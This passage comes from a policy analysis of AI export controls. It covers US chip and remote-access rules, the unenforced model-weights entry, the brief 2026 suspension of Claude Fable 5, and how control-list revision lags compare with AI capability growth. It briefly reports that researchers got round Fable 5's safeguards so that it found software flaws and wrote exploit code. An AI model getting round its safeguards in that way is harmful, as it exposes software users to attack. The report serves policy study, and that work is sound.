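| 15 January 2026 | Easier licensing of some chips for China | None, since it loosened the controls | – |
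| 19 November 2026 | Control on data centres that serve Chinese companies | Remote access to chips abroad | about 37 |

The 2022 controls covered a chip only if its processing speed and the speed of its connections to other chips both exceeded set limits. By November 2022 Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had slower connections than its A100 but the same processing speed. The bureau later concluded that some chips that the controls did not cover "could provide nearly comparable AI model training capability".

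The 2023 revision dropped the connection-speed test and relied on a chip's total processing performance. This is roughly the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. Any data-centre chip rated at 4,800 or more fell under the strictest controls.

A buyer could get round a limit of this kind by combining several smaller chips. For example, three chips rated at 1,700 each are together more powerful than one rated at 4,800. The bureau therefore added a limit on performance density, which is total processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Under the revised rule, a data-centre chip rated at 1,600 or more also falls under the strictest controls if its density is at least 5.92. A chip rated at 1,700 reaches that density if its area is no more than about 287 square millimetres.

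Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit the new limits. A second, less strict tier covered chips rated at 2,400 or more with a density of at least 1.6, and chips rated at 1,600 or more with a density of at least 3.2. The H20 performs about 296 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a rating of 2,368, too low for the first part of the tier. Its large area keeps its density at about 2.9, too low for the second part. The government stopped sales of the H20 to China by letter in April 2025, about 17 months after the limits took effect, but said that summer that it would grant licences.

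Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023) cites press reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security would update these controls at least once a year. The next two revisions dealt more with the supply chain than with chips' specifications. The bureau's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the rules that control some goods companies make abroad with American technology. Six weeks later, its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) required manufacturers to presume that certain advanced chips are controlled data-centre chips, unless they can show otherwise in one of several approved ways.

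The January 2026 rule instead loosened controls. The bureau had presumed that it would refuse licences to send chips like Nvidia's H200 to China. It now reviews applications case by case for chips rated below 21,000, more than four times the rating at which the strictest controls begin. Among other conditions, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to US customers, and an American laboratory must check the chips first. The bureau left the list entry unchanged but changed its effect considerably by treating applications differently.

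### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that can't import a chip can still rent time on one in another country, such as Malaysia. In its October 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security cited credible public reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres outside China. The rule required licences for chips going to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. The bureau took smaller steps on remote access and asked cloud companies and others what further regulation would work.

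Part of the difficulty was legal. In opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau had said that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the bureau authority over remote access, but the bill was still pending in Congress in June.

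The rule of 19 November 2026 avoids this difficulty by controlling the chips instead of the rental. An exporter needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. If a data centre takes on such customers after receiving the chips, its owner or operator needs a licence at that point. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls some of the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier data centre deployments "significant but contestable".

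The rule treats computing power as significant above a combined rating of 12 million. An H200 is rated at about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H200s. This leaves a large safety margin if the aim is to stop Chinese companies training the biggest models, because even 760 H200s running continuously at 40% of their top speed for 16-bit arithmetic would need about ten years to perform 10^26 FLOP. But the rule also aims to limit the running of advanced models, which takes far less computing than training them.

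The limit applies to each data centre, or to a group of data centres that work together as one, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting a cluster between two connected buildings. A customer could apparently stay below the limit by renting chips in smaller amounts from several unconnected data centres, though it would then be hard to use them all for one training run.

The rule also requires licences for exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files regular reports. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the Commerce Secretary can designate more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. This part of the rule should therefore be quicker to extend.

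*US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bureau said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. The rule came amid a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that the company is suspected of selling Chinese customers remote access to American chips.

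Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence and can continue serving them until 17 February 2027. That is almost 40 months after the bureau first wrote about the practice, and about a month after the comment period ends on 19 January. The bureau put the text into force only three days after releasing it.

### The control on model weights

The United States has put the weights of AI models on its control list only once. The Bureau of Industry and Security published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, on 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. The rule created entry 4E091 for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP. Exporters would have needed a licence to send these weights to any country, and the government would have judged applications by the destination,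 the model's performance and the recipient's security. The aim was for companies to store the weights of the most advanced American models abroad only under strict security.

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May. The bureau said the rule placed new worldwide requirements on a fast-moving industry, which needed time to study it and comment. So firms had four months' notice even though the bureau used its fast procedure.

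They never had to comply. On 13 May 2025, two days before the deadline, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) announced that Kessler had told staff not to enforce the rule. The bureau promised to withdraw the rule formally by regulation and to replace it later. It argued that the rule would have stifled innovation and harmed relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier.

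The bureau formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, 18 months after announcing that it would. By then, entry 4E091 had been in the regulations for 22 months without being enforced. The delay created uncertainty even though firms knew they could ignore the entry, because the rule had also moved older controls to new places in the regulations, and it was not obvious which of them the bureau still meant to enforce.

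One of these was the 2023 requirement for a licence to supply advanced chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved part of it into the section that held the new worldwide controls. After the announcement of May 2025, exporters were unsure whether the 2023 requirement had lapsed as well. More than a year later, on 31 May 2026, the bureau confirmed that it still applied, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Until then, exporters risked either breaking the law or refusing lawful business.

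The Bureau of Industry and Security didn't have to take so long to act on the AI Diffusion Rule. In September 2025 it issued an interim final rule that extended restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates. About six weeks later, its *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) suspended that rule. The AI Diffusion Rule was much larger, and the administration had promised to replace it, which gave officials a reason to wait until they had agreed on new controls. The November 2026 rule replaced some of the AI Diffusion Rule's chip controls but contained no new entry for model weights.

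### A temporary control on satellite-image software

An entry with an expiry date avoids this problem because it lapses unless someone renews it. US export rules have a temporary category, numbered 0Y521, for new technologies that no ordinary entry covers. The bureau can put an item in this category for a year and then renew the control, while the government tries to persuade other countries to adopt the same control.

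In January 2020 the bureau used the category to control software that helps automate the analysis of satellite images. Exporters needed a licence for every country except Canada. The entry was very narrow and covered a program only if, among other things, it had a graphical interface for picking out objects and trained a neural network to recognise them. The bureau renewed the control in January 2021 and again in January 2022 because Wassenaar had not adopted a matching entry. The United States can therefore use a temporary control while it waits for an international decision, but it has to keep renewing the control if that decision doesn't come.

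If the bureau had given the control on model weights the same one-year term, the control would have lapsed in January 2026, ten months before its formal withdrawal. Mayer Brown suggests the bureau could use the holding category for AI models once it has worked out which technical features make them dangerous. All developers could then see what concerns the government, which they cannot do when it writes privately to one of them.

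### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before foreign nationals anywhere, including those employed by Anthropic, could access either model. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes this as the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

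| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since release |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | 0 |
| 12 June | The letter takes effect and Anthropic switches off both models | 3 |
| 26 June | The government exempts some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff for Mythos 5 | 17 |
| 30 June | The government withdraws the controls | 21 |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide | 22 |

The controls lasted 18 days. The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a way to get round Fable 5's safeguards and make it find software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, called the result a working cyber weapon. The letter gave a different reason, the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern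 would use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), which is based on a copy of the letter.

Anthropic argued that the reported method exposed nothing new. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and China's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. The company had an interest in this conclusion, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported its position in an open letter. The government did not explain its technical concern in its letter to Anthropic. Kessler later told Congress that the government had relied on its own evaluation of the risk.

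During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked more harmless requests. According to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026), the company agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. The government can restore the restrictions if Anthropic breaks these commitments or circumstances change. Lutnick confirmed that exports of the models no longer needed a licence (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

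The legal basis was weak in several places. The letter relied partly on a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies. An expert cited by Reuters said the department had never used that power. The letter also relied on a rule about military intelligence services in particular countries, although the order covered foreigners from every country. The bureau could not easily have used its entry for model weights instead. That entry was still in the regulations, but the bureau had told its staff not to enforce it, and Fable 5's users never received the weights.

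The biggest doubt was whether answering a foreigner's question counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the argument that it could, because a rival can train its own model on many of the answers (distillation). The essay compares this with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. An engineer can sometimes reconstruct the original source code from object code, but US rules do not treat showing object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada challenged the order in court on 23 June, and the government withdrew it a week later.

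The letter also affected companies that did not receive it. On 26 June OpenAI limited the release of its next model to vetted partners at the government's request. Kessler told Congress that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary procedure for showing new models to the government before release.

### What acting alone buys and what it costs

When the United States acts alone, it can enforce an export control as soon as it decides on one. This speed matters most for items that could be sent abroad during a delay, such as model weights. The government can also use a letter to stop access to a model that runs on its developer's computers.

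It does much less to speed up the earlier stages of revision. Officials still have to notice a workaround, agree that it matters and accept the cost to American companies. They took about a year to respond to the A800, 17 months to the H20 and three years to remote access. The bureau took only five or six months to adopt some priority decisions from Wassenaar, whose text other governments had already helped to settle. Sometimes the bureau may not want to act. As of July 2026, it had not added a company to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, according to a CSIS count cited by S&P Global.

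The main drawback is narrower coverage. The June letter covered only two models from one company, though Anthropic's tests indicated that other models could find the same flaws. A general rule treats American developers alike, but it doesn't commit other governments as a Wassenaar entry would. Neither a general rule nor a Wassenaar entry would stop a Chinese developer from publishing a model trained on Chinese chips.

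The United States can extend its reach through chips because it claims control over many that foreign factories make with American technology. This works only while buyers need those chips. After a member of Congress passed on a warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace American ones, the bureau said in its 2023 rule it shared concerns about controls that put American companies at a disadvantage. Sobhan reports that after Fable 5 was suspended, some European lawmakers called the American power a "kill switch" and a reason for the EU to secure its own AI. If European customers move to models that American companies do not control, the next letter from the Commerce Department will affect fewer of them.

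## Comparing the lags with the speed of AI

Changing an international control list takes one to two years from a formal proposal, even when governments agree on the wording fairly quickly. At the recent pace, seven to thirteen new AI models would take the overall lead in that time.

The table below compares the lags with two measures of AI's speed: the median time between new leaders on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which is 48 days, and the doubling time of METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR (2026) puts the doubling time at 196 days (between six and seven months) over the long run and at about 3.5 months for recent models. The Wassenaar rows assume that a government makes a proposal in February and the plenary approves it in December. The typical American lag is the median lag in responding to the A800 chip, the H20 chip and remote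 access.

| Control list | Period measured | Lag in months | New leading models | Doublings at 7 months | Doublings at 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar, best | Proposal to US law | 15 | 9 | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| Wassenaar, typical | Proposal to EU law | 21 | 13 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Chemical schedules, best | Undisputed proposal to entry into force | 12 | 7 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| Chemical schedules, only actual change | Proposal to entry into force | 20 | 12 | 2.9 | 5.7 |
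| United States, best | Release of Claude Fable 5 to letter | 0.1 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| United States, typical | Workaround to binding response | 17 | 10 | 2.4 | 4.9 |

The American lags look long partly because they include the time officials took to notice a problem and decide what to do, while the international lags are measured only from a formal proposal. The change to the chemical schedules took 27 months if measured instead from the Salisbury poisoning in March 2018.

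Even specialists need time to notice new AI capabilities. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a single evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, and METR skips some releases because it has limited capacity. About every 17 days, OpenAI, Anthropic or Google releases a model that beats that company's previous best.

AI can advance a long way during one revision of a control list. OpenAI's o3 took the lead on Epoch's index on 16 April 2025 with a score of 147. If a government had proposed a list entry that day and the change had taken as long as the Novichok one, the entry would become binding on 7 December 2026. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). That is 27 points above o3, a larger gap than the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

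### How much safety margin a lag uses up

A long lag does no harm if the old entry has enough safety margin. Suppose an export rule covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, the best models below that threshold can complete hacking tasks that take a skilled person one hour, and officials think the danger begins at ten-hour tasks. The margin is then a factor of ten, and it shrinks as the models below the threshold improve.

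If capability doubles every *T* months and a new entry takes *L* months to bind, there are *L*/*T* doublings in the meantime. Capability therefore grows by a factor of 2^(*L*/*T*). With a safety margin of factor *M*, the list keeps pace only if that growth is smaller than *M*, which means

*L* < *T* × log2(*M*)

Here log2(*M*) is the number of doublings needed to reach *M*. A factor of ten is about 3.3 doublings.

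If capability doubles every four months, it doubles five times during a 20-month lag and grows 32-fold. If it doubles every seven months, it grows about sevenfold. A tenfold margin lasts about 13 months in the faster case and 23 in the slower one. The table adds METR's estimate for recent models and the 5.5 months that Mozilla calculated for closed models.

| Doubling time in months | Growth in 12 months | Growth in 20 months | Months a tenfold margin lasts |
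|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3.3 times | 7 times | 23 |
| 5.5 | 4.5 times | 12 times | 18 |
| 4 | 8 times | 32 times | 13 |
| 3.5 | 11 times | 53 times | 12 |

With a seven-month doubling time, a tenfold margin lasts longer than every lag in the first table, though Wassenaar's typical 21 months would leave only two months for noticing the risk and drafting a proposal. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, only the American letter is clearly fast enough. Even an undisputed change to the chemical schedules would take effect too late, unless the treaty's Executive Council acts well before its deadline.

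Each doubling of the margin adds only one doubling time. If the doubling time is four months, going from a tenfold to a hundredfold margin adds 13 months. The larger margin also brings many more harmless models under the rule.

Some people would accept that drawback. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitoring those above 10^22. The ban would apply to new models trained on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The limit is low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. The agreement would also restrict research into better training methods, which would lengthen *T* instead of shortening *L*.

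Governments can't lower a compute limit forever, because small data centres are hard to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examined the enforcement measures in eight proposed AI agreements and concluded that finding hidden chips would become infeasible before the other enforcement tasks did. Satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but might miss smaller ones. At 40% of their top speed for 16-bit arithmetic, that many H100s would perform 10^25 FLOP in about a month. A limit well below 10^25 FLOP could therefore be hard to enforce against a government that hides its chips.

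### Waiting for the next review

A fixed revision cycle adds to the lag. If a list opens for changes once a year, a risk that appears at a random time waits six months on average, and up to a year, for the next review.

The table allows 12 months from the opening of a review until a change becomes binding. This is close to the time the EU takes to adopt a Wassenaar decision. The figure is generous, because it holds only if governments agree at the first review.

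| Revision cycle | Average lag in months | Worst lag in months | Growth during worst lag, 7-month doubling | Growth during worst lag, 4-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open at any time | 12 | 12 | 3.3 times | 8 times |
| Every 3 months | 13.5 | 15 | 4.4 times | 13 times |
| Every 12 months | 18 | 24 | 11 times | 64 times |
| Every 24 months | 24 | 36 | 35 times | 512 times |

With a four-month doubling time, moving from yearly to quarterly reviews would cut the margin needed in the worst case from 64 to about 13. Allowing changes to the list at any time would cut it only to 8, because the 12 months after the review would remain. More frequent meetings are therefore a good first reform for Wassenaar, but after that, governments would gain more by speeding up national adoption.

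### Adding the gains after release

The formula needs a correction if people can improve a model after officials have tested it. If they improve it by a factor of *G*, the margin falls from *M* to *M*/*G*.

Davidson and colleagues' 2023 range of 5 to 20 times gives a rough idea of the effect on a compute limit. On some kinds of task, a limit of 10^26 FLOP would allow models that, once improved, perform like models trained with 5 × 10^26 to 2 × 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI's newer estimate of about ten times for reasoning training would put the figure at about 10^27 FLOP, but it is too uncertain to narrow the range.

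With a larger token budget, the best models in the AI Security Institute's tests could complete hacking tasks about 14 hours long instead of 2. Officials who had tested with the smaller budget and thought they had a tenfold margin would actually have had a margin of 1.4 times. That margin would last about two months if the length of task that models can complete doubled every four months, and less than four months if it doubled every seven.

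This correction reduces the margin once and does not compound with every new model. The doubling time may already include some of it, because testers tend to use better software with newer models.

### Why revision comes too late for published weights

Governments cannot recall downloaded weights, so a control list entry meant to stop a model's weights from spreading has to take effect before their release. Even the American letter about Claude Fable 5, which arrived three days after the model's release, would have come too late if Anthropic had published the weights.

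Governments get some warning because open-weight models trail closed ones. In cybersecurity the gap is six to seven months, so a government that first sees a dangerous hacking ability in a closed model has about that long to get a control-list entry into force before someone publishes equally capable weights. Even an undisputed change on the chemical timetable takes about twice as long. With a 20-month lag, the weights would be public for more than a year before the entry took effect.

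The open-weight model GLM-5.3 already has a serious hacking ability. Bogaart and colleagues report that in a controlled test it built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. It worked out the attacks from developers' security fixes that had not yet reached users. A licence requirement could still apply to GLM-5.3's successors, but it would not affect existing copies of GLM-5.3.

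To act earlier, governments would have to write an entry for an ability that no model has shown yet. They would be relying on a forecast, and firms could reasonably complain if the forecast proved wrong.

### Where the model could be wrong

The formula assumes smooth growth at a constant rate. METR found that an exponential curve fitted time horizons from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line did, but the steps between individual models are less regular. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the estimated horizon rose from about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released 2.5 months later, which would be a doubling every two months. However, the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the real change could have been anywhere from almost nothing to nearly four doublings. If one release can use up the whole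 margin, revising the list quickly afterwards does not help.

The doubling time may also shrink while governments are still negotiating. Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) put it at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports a further speed-up, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. If a four-month doubling time fell to two months halfway through a 20-month lag, capability would grow about 180-fold instead of 32-fold.

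For models below a compute limit, though, these doubling times are probably too short, because they describe the best models, which benefit from more computing power as well as better methods. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added each quarter has been doubling about every nine months. A developer who stays below a fixed limit can't use that growth for a bigger training run. If models below the limit took eight months to double in capability instead of four, their capability would grow by a factor of 5.7 during a 20-month lag.

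Doubling a benchmark result also doesn't necessarily double the danger. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark trends with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. The trends implied that in September 2026 models could complete 26.7-hour tasks with 80% reliability, 133 times OpenAI's own central estimate for internal work and 177 times Google's.

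If that gap stayed constant, it would postpone the danger by about 28 months without slowing the growth, since a factor of 133 is about seven doublings at four months each. Naam argues that the gap is widening, which would mean slower growth too. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, also found that none of six models met Epoch's standard for an employee on Epoch's own work tasks. But both comparisons concern messy professional work, and they may be less relevant to hacking, where a model can often check whether an attack has succeeded.

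Officials' estimates of the margin introduce more error than METR's timing of its human testers. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the doubling time is four months, a 10% error in it changes how long a tenfold margin lasts by little more than a month, while a 2.3-fold error in the margin changes that duration by almost five months.

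The formula applies to entries that use a measurable property, such as training compute, as a stand-in for danger. Entries that ban a use, such as handing nuclear launch authority to an AI system, do not become outdated in this way.

For those entries, a small margin is not enough even if progress is much slower than METR's data suggest. If capability doubled only once a year, a twofold margin would be gone after 12 months, about when an undisputed change on the chemical timetable would take effect. A tenfold margin would last 40 months at that pace, long enough to cover any typical lag in the first table. Whether annual revision can work therefore depends on how large a margin governments are willing to impose and how fast the models outside the rule improve.

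## Rules that need fewer revisions

If governments can't revise a list quickly and don't want a safety margin so wide that it catches many harmless models, they can try to write rules that need fewer revisions. They can tie an entry to the state of the art, the buyer's purpose or a test result. They can also impose a temporary duty while they draft the list, or slow the development of models instead.

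### Thresholds that move with the state of the art

A relative threshold is a criterion that moves with the state of the art, such as a model's rank among the world's models. China proposed one on 16 October 2026, when its Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and science ministry published a draft in Announcement No. 48. The draft would add 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to China's list of banned and restricted technology exports.

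Rong (荣, 2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, explains that the draft would restrict exports of a large model's core technology if the model meets any one of three tests:

- at least 10^26 FLOP of training compute
- at least 2 trillion parameters, another word for weights
- a place among the world's ten most capable models at the time of export

The first two tests are fixed, while the third adjusts by itself and covers models that reach the top with less compute or fewer weights. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, has only 1.6 trillion parameters, but Rong places it in the global top ten. But because a model needs to meet only one test, the rank test can add models to the list but can't remove them. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP would stay on the list even if a hundred better ones existed.

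The US control on model weights, which the government never enforced, covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP but exempted any that were less powerful than the best open-weight model. It would therefore have loosened automatically as open-weight models improved. This makes sense because requiring a licence achieves little when a buyer can download a better model.

The exemption would have freed closed models from controls quickly, because open-weight models tend to match their general ability within a few months. Open-weight models take longer to catch up in cybersecurity, so a comparison of general ability could have freed a closed model that was still better at hacking than any open-weight model.

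### Who ranks the models

Officials have to choose a ranking, and the choice matters. Song (宋, 2026), in *再度包揽全球前五！中国AI大模型周调用量环比增长50.96%*, ranks models by how many tokens customers used through OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models. In the week of 5 to 11 October, the top five were all Chinese, and three of them were light "Flash" models. Claude Opus 5.5 came eighth. The previous week's leader, an anonymous model called Space Bunny Alpha, was no longer on the list.

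The Chinese draft refers to ability, so it presumably doesn't mean popularity. But ability rankings can be too imprecise to separate tenth place from eleventh. Five of the models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released between December 2025 and April 2026 scored within 1.6 points of each other on Epoch AI's capabilities index, a difference small enough to be measurement error.

Officials also have to decide what counts as a separate model. By mid-August 2026, ten models from those three American companies had scored at least 155 on Epoch's index. If older versions are counted, a Chinese model would have had to beat at least one of these to enter the top ten. Counting only each company's best model would have left seven places open to other companies.

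Firms could take advantage of these choices. A developer could keep its best model out of public tests until it had completed an export, or postpone the export until ten better models existed. If each version counts separately in the ranking, a company could push its own older model out of the top ten by releasing several slightly different new versions.

Even an honest exporter could find it hard to plan, because a model's rank could easily change between signing a contract and delivering the weights. IT之家's *70天超10款模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site, lists ten models that Chinese companies released between 1 June and 14 August.

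### Why rank is not danger

Even a perfect ranking would not measure danger. If today's best model can break into a company's network, it will still be able to do so when ten better models exist, but the rank test will no longer cover it. The test would also require licences for ten models even if none of them could do serious harm.

Rank better indicates a country's technological lead, and the draft seems largely intended to protect that lead. Rong describes the draft as a step towards putting "technological sovereignty" first. The article traces it partly to Meta's attempt to buy Manus, which had developed an AI agent in China before moving to Singapore. The Chinese government blocked the purchase in April 2026.

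The draft also exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max both have more than 2 trillion parameters, but Rong expects their open versions to be exempt, along with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. ERNIE 5.0, a closed model of similar size, would need a licence. A developer could exempt a model by publishing its weights, which no government can undo. Under the US exemption, publishing those weights could also have exempted weaker closed models in the United States.

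### Rules about the buyer's purpose

A catch-all control goes out of date slowly because it depends mainly on what the buyer will do. On 13 May 2025, the day it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, the US Bureau of Industry and Security issued a policy statement about chips used to train AI models. The law firm Reed Smith (2025) explains that exporters may need a licence for advanced chips if they know that someone will use them to train models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

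The statement specifies no amount of training compute, so better training methods don't make it outdated. It also covers Americans who support such training and customers who use the chips through a cloud provider. It therefore applied to some rented chips 18 months before the bureau's November 2026 rule on data centres, though that rule covers far more customers.

The drawback is that exporters have to judge their customers. A seller can calculate whether a chip exceeds a performance limit, but it can't look up what a customer will train. The same chips can be used to train a customer-service assistant or a model that sorts intercepted messages. The customer may lie about its plans or not have settled them yet.

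The bureau warns against "self-blinding", so an exporter can't avoid responsibility by asking no questions. It expects exporters to vet customers, obtain end-use certificates and look closely at data centres that can supply more than 10 megawatts to advanced chips. Its warning signs include a sudden jump in orders, a residential address and a data centre without adequate infrastructure. These signs may reveal that a buyer is hiding something, but they don't show whether a model is military or civilian.

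Reed Smith notes that violations can bring civil or criminal penalties, and that the bureau can blacklist a foreign company that supplies these uses even if the company broke no rule. A cautious exporter may therefore refuse lawful customers. The treaty-wide ban on toxic chemicals as weapons has a similar difficulty because it also depends on intent. A catch-all control is even weaker against the release of open weights, since a developer who publishes a model has no particular buyer to investigate.

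### Thresholds based on tested abilities

The Chinese draft also sets several thresholds for what AI agents can do, which do not become outdated as training gets cheaper. According to Rong, the draft would restrict the technology if an agent meets any one of the first three sets of conditions in the table, or everything in the fourth.

| Ability | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Planning | Splits a job into a chain of at least 20 subtasks with 80% accuracy, and succeeds at 90% of the subtasks |
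| Teamwork | At least 60 agents work together, take no more than twice as long as one agent and reach 85% consistency |
| Use of tools | Works with at least 200 outside tools, picks the right one 90% of the time and succeeds 90% of the time when combining three or more |
| Fast decisions | Plans at least 20 steps deep or runs at least 10 agents at once, responds within 200 milliseconds while controlling at least 10 units, and beats 90% of people on standard game tests |

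These numbers are less exact than they look. If an agent has a 90% chance of success at each of 20 subtasks, and the results are independent, it completes all 20 only about 12% of the time. The same agent could also reach 90% on easy subtasks and fall short on hard ones. Whoever chooses the tasks therefore strongly influences which agents need a licence.

The thresholds also measure general competence more than danger. Rong expects they could restrict how Tencent, Alibaba and other companies transfer ordinary office agents abroad. The condition on fast decisions might even cover the technology behind AI players of *StarCraft II*, a strategy game, although companies could still sell the games themselves.

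An entry could instead name a specific harm, such as breaking into a defended company network without help. Officials might not need to revise that wording for years, but they would have to keep revising the test of whether a model can do it. The UK's AI Security Institute had to do this in 2026, when it spent five months building Zero Energy, a harder network than The Last Ones, but models had beaten both by November.

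Five months is still much less than the 12 to 21 months that an international list change takes. A testing institute can also raise a token budget or adopt better agent software without waiting for a plenary. But these choices can determine whether a model needs a licence, so a developer that tests its own model has a reason to choose a small token budget.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants US law to include ability thresholds too. His proposal, as summarised by Parekh (2026) in *AI*, would block the training or deployment of models above certain thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. A regulator would then have to test the safeguards as well as the model. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, agrees that the government should be able to block dangerous models, but thinks such decisions will inevitably involve contested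 judgements given the state of risk assessment. Lifland would prefer to limit the computing power that companies use for AI research.

### Duties that begin with the draft

China began requiring exporters to register exports before it had finalised its revised control list. The Ministry of Commerce applied the requirement to the listed technologies from 16 October, the day it published the draft, although the public could comment until 15 November. The requirement lasts until the revised list takes effect and includes exports already under way.

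An exporter must register before selling a listed technology to a foreign buyer or licensing it for use abroad. Registration is also required when the technology's owner or controller becomes a foreign entity, and the ministry can add other cases by notice. The exporter must report the parties, the destination, the technology and its intended use, and the expected value of the deal.

For this reporting duty, registration removes all the lag after the drafting stage. It also gives officials information about real exports while they are still setting the thresholds. But firms only have to report, not obtain permission, so a firm that expects the final list to block a deal has a reason to register and complete the deal quickly.

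Firms also have to follow definitions that may change after the comments. China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026) cites Leonhard Xu of the consultancy Sinolytics as saying that the requirement applied immediately, even to ongoing exports. Ting Peng, a trade lawyer, added that it could affect cross-border investments, intellectual property deals and other corporate transactions, particularly in biopharmaceuticals.

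An international group could do the same by having each formal proposal trigger registration in every member state. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's timetable, firms would start reporting about a year before an undisputed entry took effect. Wassenaar would first have to publish its proposals, which are now confidential, and its members would need national laws that let them impose the registration duty immediately.

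### Waiting periods

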